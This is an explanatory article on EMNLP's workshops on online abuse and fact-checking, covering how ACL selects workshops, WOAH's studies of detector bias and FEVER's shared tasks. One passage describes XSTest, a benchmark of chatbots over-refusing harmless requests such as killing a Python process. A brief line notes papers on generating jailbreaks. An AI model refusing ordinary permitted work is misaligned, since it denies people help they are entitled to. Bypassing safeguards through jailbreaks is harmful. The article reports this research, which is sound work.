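# Workshops at EMNLP on online harms, fact-checking and trustworthy NLP

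## How workshops come to be held with EMNLP

The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is one of the main yearly conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer systems that handle human language. It began in 1996 as a workshop with 14 accepted papers. The thirtieth edition, in Suzhou in 2025, drew over 8,000 submissions and accepted more than 3,000, according to the general chair's welcome on Underline's *EMNLP 2025* page. Some twenty smaller meetings on specialised subjects share the venue with the main programme.

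Three of those subjects are relevant to the safety of AI systems. The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) covers abusive content online, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) runs competitions in automatic fact-checking, and a group of workshops including TrustNLP covers how far people can rely on language models. Organizers apply again for each edition, so none of these series belongs to EMNLP. A committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's learned society, decides whether each workshop goes ahead and at which conference.

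The society's main yearly meeting is also called ACL. Below, "the ACL conference" means the meeting and "ACL" means the society. The regional conferences are EACL for Europe, NAACL for the Americas and AACL for Asia and the Pacific.

### What a workshop is for

A co-located workshop is a one- or two-day meeting at a larger conference's venue, with its own organizers, reviewing and proceedings (the published volume of accepted papers). The schedule for the 2025 ACL conference in Vienna had one day of tutorials, three days of main conference and then two days of workshops (ACL, *2025Q3 Reports*, 2025).

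ACL's *Call for workshops* (2025), which covered EMNLP 2026, makes organizers responsible for publicizing the workshop, arranging reviews, preparing the proceedings and running the event. They should recruit enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews and for no reviewer to have more than three papers. The only financial help they receive is one free workshop registration for an invited speaker. If they deliver the proceedings late, the workshop is left out of the conference's unified proceedings and author indexes, which hurts authors who wanted a publication. Workshops may also accept non-archival work, which authors present but do not publish in the proceedings.

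Some workshops add a shared task, though ACL does not require one. In this kind of competition, teams build systems for the same problem and the organizers score them on the same hidden test data. The organizers usually supply a baseline, a simple system of their own that entries should beat. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER)*, counted 23 teams in their first competition, 19 of which beat the baseline. A shared task gives a small field a common way to compare systems, and it brings in people who might not otherwise have written a paper on the subject.

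In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the two officers who oversee workshops across the society's conferences give two reasons for researchers to organize a workshop when they could submit to the main conference. A workshop gives people in a subfield a place to publish their research and a place to meet. Both matter most when a field is new and the majority of NLP researchers may undervalue it. The officers' case against automatic places for old workshops depends on this reasoning.

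### From proposal to venue

A workshop proposal has two pages for the workshop itself and up to two more for the organizers, the programme committee (the reviewers) and references. The main pages describe the topic, the technical needs, the plans for remote attendance and the efforts at diversity and inclusion. A returning workshop also reports how many times it has been held and where, how many papers it received and accepted last time, and roughly how many people came. Proposals that break the format rules or omit required information are subject to rejection without review (desk rejection).

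The fullest account of what happens next is ACL's *2025 \*CL Workshops*, a public report by the workshop chairs, whom each conference appoints for the year. (The asterisk stands for the whole family of conferences.) In the 2025 cycle, one committee chose the workshops for NAACL, the ACL conference and EMNLP together. It received 139 proposals, up from 99 the year before, and had only about three weeks to consider them, because ACL closed submissions on 1 October 2024 and promised answers by 23 October.

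According to the chairs, two workshop chairs and the ACL workshop officer reviewed each proposal, and each person reviewed 45 to 48. Then everyone read the reviews and voted on all the proposals except those they had reviewed or had a conflict of interest with. The committee met to turn the votes into a first list. It started its discussion of each proposal from the reviews and used numerical scores only when it had to choose between a pair, such as two workshops on similar topics. The members also considered how new the proposal was compared with the main conference, how large its community was or how much it needed to grow, and whether the major topics of the field would appear at all three conferences. In an ethical check, the officers had concerns about three proposals. The committee rejected one, which was for military and defense purposes. The other two had an organizer at a university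 in a settlement in the occupied West Bank, and the committee did not reject them on that ground.

The first list had more workshops than the buildings could hold, so the committee asked organizers with overlapping topics whether they would combine. Ten proposals became five workshops, and two others offered to shrink to half a day. Where organizers refused to merge, only one workshop on the topic could go ahead, even when the committee saw no meaningful difference in quality. A rejection in that cycle is therefore weak evidence of a proposal's merit.

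The last step was to assign each workshop to a conference. The workshop officer drafted a plan that gave as many workshops as possible their first preference while balancing sizes and topics, and the other members revised it. First preferences were 68.4% for the ACL conference, 17.1% for EMNLP and 14.6% for NAACL. EMNLP was the most common second preference, at 42.1%, followed by the ACL conference at 28.9% and NAACL at 15.8%; the rest had no second preference. ACL's chairs write that they overrode preferences in only a few cases, where the alternative was to reject the workshop.

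The two reports disagree on how many workshops were accepted. The chairs count 77, while the officers count 74, with 29 at the ACL conference, 25 at NAACL and 20 at EMNLP. Neither report explains the difference, but the officers' own acceptance rate of 55% fits 77 out of 139 better than 74. By the officers' figures, EMNLP took 27% of the workshops but had only 17.1% of first preferences, so a fair number of its workshops had probably asked for another conference first. One can therefore infer little from the fact that a given workshop met at EMNLP in a given year.

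Workshops also compete for places outside NLP. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for its 2026 edition, according to its announcement (NeurIPS, 2026), a lower rate than ACL's. ACL's officers were alarmed by how much their own rate had changed since 2023, when four conferences offered 89 slots, enough for 83 workshops, some of which ran for two days.

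### The rules for 2026 and 2027

Organizers tend to avoid the year's first conference because it leaves them the least time to prepare. For 2026, ACL therefore split the process into two calls. The first covered EACL and the ACL conference, with a deadline in September 2025. The committee could accept a proposal, reject it, or invite the organizers to revise it and resubmit it for AACL or EMNLP. Rejected proposals could not be resubmitted in the second round. The second call closed on 16 January 2026, with decisions due on 20 February, about eight months before EMNLP met in Budapest.

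The split lasted one year. ACL's *Call for workshop proposals for the 2027 conference cycle* (2026) put five conferences into a single round: EACL, COLING (an international conference on computational linguistics), NAACL, the ACL conference and EMNLP. The deadline was 4 September 2026. EMNLP 2027 was provisionally planned for early November in Mexico or Central America, so anyone proposing a workshop there had to apply about fourteen months ahead, before ACL had settled the venue.

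The 2027 call is also stricter about withdrawal. Both 2026 calls already included a one-year ban on new proposals, but only for organizers who failed badly in their duties. Under the new rule, organizers must list every conference where they could not hold the workshop for logistical reasons. ACL treats any conference they don't list as acceptable to them, and if they later withdraw because of the venue, they all lose the right to propose a workshop for a year. Organizers may still state a first and a second preference.

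### Where WOAH and FEVER have met

Both older series have often changed host conferences under these arrangements. WOAH started in 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online (ALW) and took its present name in 2020, as WOAH's *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2020) records. FEVER started in 2018. The table gives the host of each edition, with EMNLP in bold.

| Year | WOAH (ALW until 2019) | FEVER |
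|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1st: ACL conference, Vancouver | none |
| 2018 | 2nd: **EMNLP**, Brussels | 1st: **EMNLP**, Brussels |
| 2019 | 3rd: ACL conference, Florence | 2nd: **EMNLP**, Hong Kong |
| 2020 | 4th: **EMNLP**, online | 3rd: ACL conference, online † |
| 2021 | 5th: ACL conference, online † | 4th: **EMNLP**, Punta Cana † |
| 2022 | 6th: NAACL, Seattle † | 5th: ACL conference, Dublin † |
| 2023 | 7th: ACL conference, Toronto † | 6th: EACL, Dubrovnik † |
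| 2024 | 8th: NAACL, Mexico City | 7th: **EMNLP**, Miami † |
| 2025 | 9th: ACL conference, Vienna | 8th: ACL conference, Vienna |
| 2026 | 10th: **EMNLP**, Budapest (as announced) | 9th: EACL, Rabat |

The years match the lists in the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive of papers: *Workshop on Abusive Language Online (ALW)* for 2017 to 2020, *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* for 2021 to 2025, and *Workshop on Fact Extraction and Verification (FEVER)* for 2020 onwards. Those lists do not name the host conferences, so the hosts are taken from the proceedings and announcements of individual editions, including Chung, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 2024)*, and FEVER's *The Second Workshop on Fact Extraction and Verification*. A dagger marks a host not checked against such a document.

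WOAH has held three of its ten editions at EMNLP and FEVER four of its nine. The only year both met there was 2018. As a rough guide to their size, the Anthology lists 15 papers in the first ALW volume and 39 in the 2025 WOAH volume. For FEVER, it lists 8 papers in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 12 in 2026.

### Do old workshops crowd out new ones?

WOAH has had ten editions, so it is among the workshops affected by a debate over how long any workshop should last. Under what ACL's officers call a de facto agreement, long-standing workshops are accepted and get the conference they choose. The officers want to end this. They argue that once a subfield's papers appear regularly at the main conferences, it no longer needs a separate place to publish, though its members may still want to meet. They cite BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks, as an example. They also argue that each old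 series takes a slot that a new field could use, and that some organizers, sure of acceptance, put little effort into the proposal or into keeping the topic up to date.

The remedies the officers list are meant to separate meeting from publishing. A mature workshop might become a half-day community meeting without proceedings, a journal, or a main conference track run by the workshop's organizers, or it might leave the ACL conferences altogether. ACL could also make every proposal compete on equal terms, though the officers expect established workshops to complain much more forcefully than young ones if they lose. They suggest a term limit of, say, ten editions to decide when a workshop should change its form, with an easy procedure for extending it by a set number of years, perhaps three. They consider some old workshops still plainly needed, such as the Linguistic Annotation Workshop, which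 has run for almost twenty years.

As that exception shows, a workshop's age is easy to count but doesn't settle whether its field still needs its own meeting, which is what the officers care about. A long-lived workshop can pass that test while a five-year-old one fails it. Their report also gives no figure for how many slots the old series take up, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. ACL's chairs agree that the growing set of long-standing workshops limits the room for others, but they also list long-running workshops among the things a good programme should include.

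ACL has not put the limit into force. EMNLP 2026 accepted the eleventh workshop on financial technology and NLP (NaCTeM, *11th Workshop on Financial Technology and Natural Language Processing accepted at EMNLP*, 2026), and the thirteenth Web-as-Corpus workshop was also scheduled there (Laippala, *13th Web-as-Corpus Workshop @ EMNLP 2026 (Hungary)*, 2026). BlackboxNLP announced its ninth edition for the same conference. WOAH's organizers are planning an eleventh edition, which would have needed an extension under the officers' proposal. In August 2026, *Join Us in Organising the 11th Edition of the WOAH Workshop!* (Calabrese, 2026) invited volunteers to join its committee.

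Zeerak Talat of the University of Edinburgh has a part in both selecting workshops and organizing one. Talat is one of ACL's two workshop officers in the ACL call for 2027, alongside Terra Blevins, and one of the seven organizers of WOAH 2026 in the call for papers by Calabrese (2026), *10th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) @EMNLP*. Talat's work on the series goes back at least to the 2019 proceedings, which give the surname as Waseem. Such overlap is common in the field, and under the voting rule of the 2025 cycle, nobody votes on a proposal in which they have a conflict of interest. ACL's chairs add that the committee turned down some proposals from its own members, including the workshop officer. They do not say whether a member with a conflict also stays out of the discussion after the vote, or who drafts the venue assignment for a workshop that the officer helps to organize.

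## The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms

Before 2026, WOAH last met at EMNLP on 20 November 2020, when the conference was online. The organizers were Seyi Akiwowo of Glitch, a British group that campaigns against online abuse; Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google; Bertie Vidgen of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; and Zeerak Waseem (now Talat), then at the University of Sheffield. Talat had also organized the first edition in 2017, with Wendy Hui Kyong Chung, Dirk Hovy and Joel Tetreault, according to the history of the workshop in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026).

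The organizers choose a theme each year for the talks and panels, though papers need not follow it. Earlier themes included professional content moderators and the experiences of people who receive a lot of abuse. The 2020 theme was social bias and unfairness in abuse detection. In WOAH's final call for papers, the organizers wrote that many detectors make more mistakes on posts from some groups of people than on posts from others. A platform that relies on such a detector may silence people who already receive a disproportionate amount of abuse.

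WOAH received 53 submissions that year, 42 of them from academics, and selected 24. Only three came from civil society, although the organizers had opened a new track for it. The track let charities and campaign groups submit case studies of harassment, accounts of failed moderation, or recommendations to platforms without writing them up as research papers. Two of the selected submissions were reports of this kind. The authors in the proceedings worked in ten countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

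### What the RightsCon panel asked for

The organizers also held a session on the subject at RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, and 113 people attended. Akiwowo chaired a panel of Maria Rodriguez, Caroline Sinders and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil. In *Online Abuse and Human Rights*, Prabhakaran, Waseem and colleagues (2020) searched the transcript for topics that the panellists had raised at least twice, and used them to propose four changes that NLP researchers could make immediately.

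They want researchers to study abuse in its context. Most datasets contain isolated pieces of text and don't record who wrote to whom, whether one person or a crowd was attacking, or what was happening offline. Sinders gave the example of Pepe the Frog, a comic character that became a far-right symbol in the United States and then a protest symbol in Hong Kong. A detector given only the image or the name cannot distinguish these uses.

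They also want research on responses to abuse other than detecting offensive posts. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil pointed out that the harm may already have happened by the time a detector flags a post. He tries to predict which conversations will turn toxic. Others study counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge abuse. The report recommends that researchers consider how any of these methods could be misused, since a system that looks for abuse has to scan everyone's messages.

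The other two requests are for researchers. The first is to stop assuming that NLP is the answer and to work more closely with the people who receive abuse. On Wikipedia, for example, showing experienced editors a fixed message when they dealt with newcomers helped the newcomers fit in. The second is to make models easier to interpret and explain their limits in ordinary language, because outsiders cannot hold a platform to account for a system they don't understand.

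The proposed reforms are based on a panel of only three people, and the workshop's own organizers drew up the list. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that the panellists may not share all the views in the report. The list is therefore better evidence of what the organizers wanted from their field than of what human rights groups wanted from it.

### The shared exploration

The 2020 edition also tried an alternative to the shared task called a "shared exploration", in which everyone works on the same data but nobody is ranked. The organizers asked for analyses of bias and reviewed them on three criteria instead of one metric. They argued in WOAH's call that a single metric can encourage sophisticated engineering with little attention to a study's wider significance. A leaderboard also doesn't reward a team for finding a flaw in the labels.

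The data came from discussion pages on the English Wikipedia. One part of the collection, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, has over 100,000 comments, each with judgments from several crowd workers on whether it contained a personal attack. It also includes demographic details for some of the workers, which most datasets of the time left out. WOAH (2020) arranged for people who wanted to study annotators on another site to access moderated comments from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

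The exploration produced only three papers, two of them from the same group at the Technical University of Munich. Still, two of the three show rather well what a leaderboard can miss. A year later, WOAH (2021) introduced what it called its first official shared task, on detecting hateful memes.

### Does a detector work on other data?

*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) trained a detector on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. The detector was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, further trained to separate toxic comments from normal ones. Ten crowd workers labelled each training comment by majority vote. "Toxic" meant rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the conversation.

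The tweets came from two other datasets with different categories. One had general abuse, hate against groups, and normal tweets, and the other had sexist and racist tweets. The table gives the share of tweets that the detector classified correctly, first when trained on all the Wikipedia data and then after the researchers removed some harmless training comments.

| Tweets | Number | Correct, full training data | Correct, after removal |
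|---|---|---|---|
| General abuse | 27,150 | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% | 67% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% | 30% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% | 40% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% | 97% |

The detector had an overall F1 score of 0.90 out of a possible 1, but it missed about three quarters of the sexist tweets. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are really abusive with the share of abusive items that the detector finds. Here the researchers averaged it over the toxic and normal classes. General abuse makes up 72% of the abusive tweets in the test set, so the overall score can be high even when the detector misses most of a less common kind of abuse.

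Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko give two explanations. The first is that Wikipedia's definition of toxicity is close to general abuse but not to sexism or racism, which can be polite. The second is that the topics differ. The researchers used a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words they have in common, to sort the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. Eleven of these were about Wikipedia itself, including editing, sources and copyright. They accounted for 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. When the researchers trained a detector on these topics alone, it labelled many ordinary tweets as toxic, because nearly all its harmless examples had been about running an encyclopedia.

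The last column of the table shows the results after removing the harmless comments on these topics. Every class improved, and the F1 score on Wikipedia's own test data stayed at 0.89. Removing all the Wikipedia-specific comments, including the toxic ones, helped a little less and made the detector slightly worse on racist tweets, but a team can do this before paying anyone to label the data. The detector still misses most sexist tweets, finding 30% instead of 26%, because changing the mix of topics doesn't fix a definition that leaves out most sexism.

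The experiments also support the organizers' doubts about single metrics. In the full training data, normal comments outnumbered toxic ones by about ten to one. When the researchers cut the data to equal numbers of each, the new detector found more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets. The F1 score barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.896, which hides a difference that would matter to moderators. With equal numbers of toxic and normal comments, a training set of 30,000 did no better than one of 10,000.

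### Do the annotators change the labels?

The other study, *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020), compared annotators of the personal-attack data by gender, age, education and first language. Of the 4,053 crowd workers who labelled the data, 2,190 had given demographic details.

For each comparison, they picked comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. They then made three versions of the dataset with the same comments but with labels from six members of one group, six members of the other, or three of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each version, drawing different annotators every time, and compared the F1 scores. The table shows the average scores on labels from the mixed group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets of scores came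 from the same distribution.

| Source of the training labels | Average F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.829 / 0.838 | 0.83 |
| English as first language / another language | 0.816 / 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 0.883 / 0.863 | below 0.000001 |
| High school or less / more education | 0.873 / 0.839 | below 0.000001 |

Gender made no significant difference, although Binns and colleagues had found one in 2017 for offensive comments. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suspect the results differ because people may agree more on what counts as a personal attack than on what is offensive. The other three characteristics did matter. The researchers conclude that a single "correct" set of labels will produce a biased system, even when the labels draw equally on every group.

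The tiny p-values make the result look stronger than it is. All 20 classifiers in a set worked with the same pool of comments, so the test rules out luck in the training and in the choice of annotators, but it is weak evidence that the gap would appear on other comments. The gaps range from two to five points. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels also beat the others at predicting non-native speakers' labels, by 0.818 to 0.786, and the same happened with age and education. This is odd, because if the groups only had different standards, a classifier should do best on labels from the group that trained it. Some groups' labels may be better for training, perhaps because those annotators notice more of the attacks, which is how the researchers explain the result for native speakers.

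### How the same detector gets different error rates

Both studies matter to anyone reading a published error rate, because the rate depends on the mix of abuse in the test set. The detector from the first study misses 6% of general abuse and 74% of sexist tweets. On a test set of 900 tweets containing general abuse and 100 sexist tweets, it would miss 54 of the former and 74 of the latter, for a miss rate of 12.8%. With 500 of each, the same detector would miss 30 and 370, for a miss rate of 40%.

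A detector's measured miss rate can change when different annotators label the same comments. Suppose a detector flags 20 of 100 comments. One group of annotators labels 20 comments as attacks, and the detector flagged 16 of them, so it missed 4 of 20, or 20%. A second group labels the same 20 as attacks, plus five more that the detector did not flag. By this group's labels, it missed 9 of 25, or 36%. More data will not settle which figure is right. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, and for a platform that is a policy decision.

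### The same problems with large language models

Both studies date from when researchers trained a small model for each task. A large language model (LLM) can classify posts from written instructions with few or no examples, so the choice of training comments matters less now. But people still have to define abuse and label the test data.

Nine of the 38 archival papers from the ninth edition, in 2025, name LLMs in their titles (WOAH, 2025). Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher sorted definitions of hate speech into a taxonomy and measured how the definition affected LLMs given no training examples. This is the LLM version of Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's mismatch between "toxic" and "sexist". Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher gave LLMs personas so that a model's labels could vary the way different people's do. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser tested prompting for detecting hate speech across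 languages.

Other papers in the volume were about harm from the models themselves. Atil and colleagues tested whether LLMs can rank how harmful the output of smaller LLMs is, and concluded in their title that "We are Not There Yet". This conclusion applies to models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Others covered filters for harmful prompts, generating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and searching LLMs for social bias.

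Later work on the language gap includes *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (August 2026), which proposes "Missed-in-Urdu" scores to measure how inconsistently LLMs detect hate speech across scripts.

### From abuse detection to safety tests

Some of WOAH's organizers went on to build safety tests for language models. The connection is HateCheck, a 2021 test for hate speech detectors whose creators included Vidgen, Talat and Paul Röttger, an organizer of the 2024 workshop. *Multilingual HateCheck* later appeared as a poster at WOAH. HateCheck consists of short written cases, each of which tests one ability. Some cases are hateful, while others only look hateful, such as a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. A detector that reacts to particular words will fail the cases that only look hateful, and the developer can see exactly where it fails. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko had already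 found the same weakness in their detector, which correctly classified only 26% of the few normal tweets in the topic made up mostly of swear words.

Röttger, Vidgen and others used this design for XSTest, which they released in 2023 to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. A typical prompt asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task. XSTest has 250 safe prompts like this and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Vidgen also led SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous requests in areas such as self-harm and fraud, which a model should always refuse.

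The main practice that carried over from abuse detection to chatbot safety testing is counting both missed harms and false alarms. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests but do terribly on XSTest's safe prompts, just as a detector that flags every post catches all the abuse but also flags harmless posts. Disagreement among annotators carried over too, because people have to judge whether a model's reply is harmful, and they may disagree about that as much as they do about Wikipedia comments.

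### The tenth edition and after

The organizers set WOAH's tenth edition for 29 October 2026, at EMNLP in Budapest. Three of the seven had also organized the 2025 edition: Agostina Calabrese (the AI company Cohere, formerly University of Edinburgh), Christine de Kock (University of Melbourne) and Talat. The others were Thomas Davidson (Rutgers University), Urja Khurana (Delft University of Technology), Marta Marchiori Manerba (University of Turin) and Paloma Piot (Universidade da Coruña).

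The theme was "Ten Years of WOAH: Reflecting on Progress and New Frontiers". In the first call for papers, Calabrese and the other organizers wrote that the field had often prioritized detection over intervention, and widely used languages over other languages and regions. It had also paid too little attention to what users can do for themselves, to platforms' incentives and to the experience of people who face abuse. Researchers still did not agree on what "harm" means, which makes it hard to compare datasets or models.

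In 2020 the RightsCon report criticised the focus on detection, and WOAH (2022) criticised the concentration on English and other Western European languages. The titles in the 2025 proceedings suggest that both criticisms were still fair. Of the 38 archival titles, 18 include some form of "detect" or "classify", while two mention counterspeech or countering hate. Several name a language other than English, but all of those languages are European. The programme included work on Indonesia and Brazil only as civil society reports or other non-archival contributions. Titles are a crude measure, and the organisers can only choose from what people submit, but they have some influence through prizes. The two awards in 2025 went to a paper on feminist ethics in content moderation and one on football fans' effect on online discussion.

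In 2025, WOAH accepted 53% of its 72 archival submissions and 73% of its 15 non-archival ones. As the number of submissions grew, the organizers applied their submission rules more strictly. They noticed that this especially hurt people from outside NLP, whom the workshop had been trying to attract since 2020.

The organizers started a mentorship programme for the tenth edition. Newcomers could propose a project and describe the help they needed, and a mentor would meet them at least three times before the deadline. The organizers encouraged mentees to make their mentors co-authors. Calabrese sent out the call on 27 March, registration closed on 10 April, and the organizers planned to match mentees with mentors by 25 April, two months before papers were due. Two months may be enough time to help a sociologist turn finished research into an NLP paper, but it is hardly enough to begin a joint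 project.

In August, Calabrese sent out a call for volunteers to organize the eleventh edition, without naming a venue. Volunteers had until 25 August to apply, ten days before ACL's deadline for 2027 workshops.

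## The FEVER workshop and its fact-checking competitions

The first FEVER workshop was held on 1 November 2018, at EMNLP in Brussels. Its founders were James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos of the University of Sheffield, Oana Cocarascu of Imperial College London, and Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal of Amazon, whose research office in Cambridge sponsored the meeting. In the proceedings, *Fact Extraction and VERification* (2018), they describe two problems they wanted researchers to work on together. Most facts on the web are in ordinary prose, which computers cannot easily turn into structured data, and some of what people publish there is false. The workshop accepted 14 of 23 ordinary submissions, and its competition brought in 15 more papers. Zeerak Talat, the WOAH organizer, was a reviewer.

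### The 2018 task

The competition used a dataset of 185,445 claims, described in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes in ways that changed the meaning. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then judged whether Wikipedia supported the claim, refuted it or did not have enough information. For claims they judged supported or refuted, they also recorded the sentences that served as evidence. Their agreement on the verdicts was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

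A competing system received only the claim and had to return both a verdict and the evidence. One claim was that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To confirm it, a system needed a sentence from the page on the riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and another from the page on the county. About 17% of the claims required more than one sentence as evidence.

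Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, found that most teams divided the work into three steps:

1. **Find pages.** The system picks out names and phrases in the claim and searches Wikipedia for them. The winning team, UNC-NLP, matched keywords to page titles and ranked the pages by how many people viewed them. This worked partly because the organizers had drawn their claims from the most visited pages.
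2. **Pick sentences.** The system compares the claim with each sentence on those pages and keeps the most relevant. UNC-NLP trained a neural network to do this.
3. **Give a verdict.** A classifier reads the claim beside the chosen sentences and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open. This is known as natural language inference.

The main measure was the FEVER score, the share of claims for which a system gives the right verdict and, if the verdict is "supported" or "refuted", also returns at least one complete set of evidence. A system gets no credit for partial evidence, but returning extra sentences doesn't lower its score. The table shows the rule applied to five invented claims.

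| Claim | Correct verdict | System's verdict | Evidence returned | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows through Budapest. | Supported | Supported | A sentence placing Budapest on the Danube | 1 |
| Brussels is the capital of France. | Refuted | Refuted | A sentence on the population of Brussels | 0 |
| The composer of *The Magic Flute* was born in Salzburg. | Supported | Supported | A sentence naming the composer, but none on his birthplace | 0 |
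| Marie Curie disliked strawberries. | Not enough information | Not enough information | None | 1 |
| Mount Everest is in Africa. | Refuted | Supported | A sentence placing Everest in the Himalayas | 0 |

Four of the five verdicts are right, so the system's accuracy is 80%, but its FEVER score is only 40%.

Of the 23 teams, 19 beat the baseline's score of 27.45%, and UNC-NLP won with 64.21%. But even a program that answered "not enough information" every time would have beaten the baseline, scoring 33.33%, because the test set had equal numbers of each verdict. Only 15 teams scored higher than that. Much of the difference between systems came from how well they retrieved evidence. UNC-NLP gave the right verdict without complete evidence for 4% of claims, while the baseline did so for 21%.

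The score also depended on how thoroughly the annotators had searched Wikipedia. After the competition, volunteers checked evidence that the systems had found for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of valid evidence, and 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that could be supported or refuted from Wikipedia. The volunteers mostly saw claims that many systems had got wrong, so the error rate in the whole dataset was probably lower.

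### Can a system guess the verdict from the claim alone?

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a version of BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It gave the right verdict 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, and was only 8 percentage points behind UNC-NLP's system, which read the evidence.

They traced this to how annotators had written the false claims. The easiest way to make a true sentence false is to negate it, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all training claims were refuted. For "failed to" the figure was 88%. BERT might also have learned the facts from Wikipedia, which its developers had used to train it. To test this, the researchers trained a simpler model whose word representations started out random, so it had no outside information.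 It still reached 54.1%.

They then built a test in which a claim's wording gave no clue to whether it was true. They took a real pair of claim and evidence, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence confirming it, and wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence called him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produced two refuted claims. Each claim was therefore supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other, so a system that ignored the evidence would score 50%. UNC-NLP's system fell from 81.8% on ordinary claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and a BERT model that read the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

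BERT's score may have dropped partly because the invented evidence contradicted facts it had already learned. But an older type of model with much less background knowledge dropped just as sharply, from 80.8% to 55.9%. Giving more weight in training to claims that broke the pattern raised BERT's score on the new pairs by only about three points.

The FEVER score only partly protects against this problem. A system that reads only the claim has no evidence to return, but a system can still find the right sentences and then guess the verdict from the claim. Still, evidence does help on the original data. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a newer model, gave the right verdict for 61.5% of FEVER claims without evidence and 88.9% with it.

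### FEVER 2.0: building, breaking and fixing

At EMNLP 2019 in Hong Kong, the organizers let teams attack each other's systems. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe three phases in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. "Builders" submitted systems trained on the 2018 data. "Breakers" wrote up to 1,000 new claims meant to cause errors, with equal numbers for each verdict. They could test small batches on the systems twice a day. "Fixers" received half of these claims and used them to improve a system. Three new builders, three breakers and one fixer qualified. The organizers also entered the 2018 baseline and that year's four best systems.

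A breaker could easily cause errors with ungrammatical or wrongly labelled claims, so the organizers checked the claims by hand. An attack's "potency" was the share of its claims that were valid, multiplied by the systems' average shortfall from a perfect FEVER score. If 80% of the claims were valid and the systems averaged 30%, the potency was 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A system's "resilience" was its average FEVER score over all the attacks, with more weight on attacks with more valid claims.

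| System | FEVER score on the 2018 test | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN (new) | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP (new) | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI (new) | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Every system did much worse on the attacks, and the most resilient, Papelo, had the second-lowest score on the ordinary test. Answering "not enough information" to everything would have given a resilience of about 33%, which only three of the eight systems beat. The only fixer, CUNLP, raised its resilience to 36.61% and its FEVER score to 68.80%, the best of the year.

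The most potent qualifying attack, at 66.83%, came from the team TMLab, which generated many of its claims with the language model GPT-2. CUNLP's attacks included rewriting dates, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005". On nine paraphrased claims from TMLab, the systems gave the right verdict 43% of the time on average, but no system found the right evidence for any of them. This sample is too small to show much about how common the problem was.

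FEVER 2.0 showed that systems with high scores on the 2018 test did less well on unfamiliar claims. It did not directly address Schuster and colleagues' objection, because many of the attacks made claims harder in other ways, such as by requiring arithmetic or facts from several pages.

### FEVEROUS: evidence in tables

The next competition at EMNLP, in 2021, used a new dataset of 87,026 claims. The evidence could be sentences from Wikipedia, cells from its tables, or both. For example, a system might have to find and compare two cells to check whether one footballer scored more goals than another in a season. The baseline in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) got both the verdict and the evidence right for 18% of claims, compared with 32% for the first baseline on the original FEVER data.

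Aly and colleagues knew about the claim-only problem, so while building the dataset they tracked biases that a model could exploit and tried to reduce them. This addressed the problem more directly than FEVER 2.0 did. But people still wrote the claims for the test, and such claims may not resemble the ones that fact-checkers deal with.

### AVeriTeC: real claims and the web

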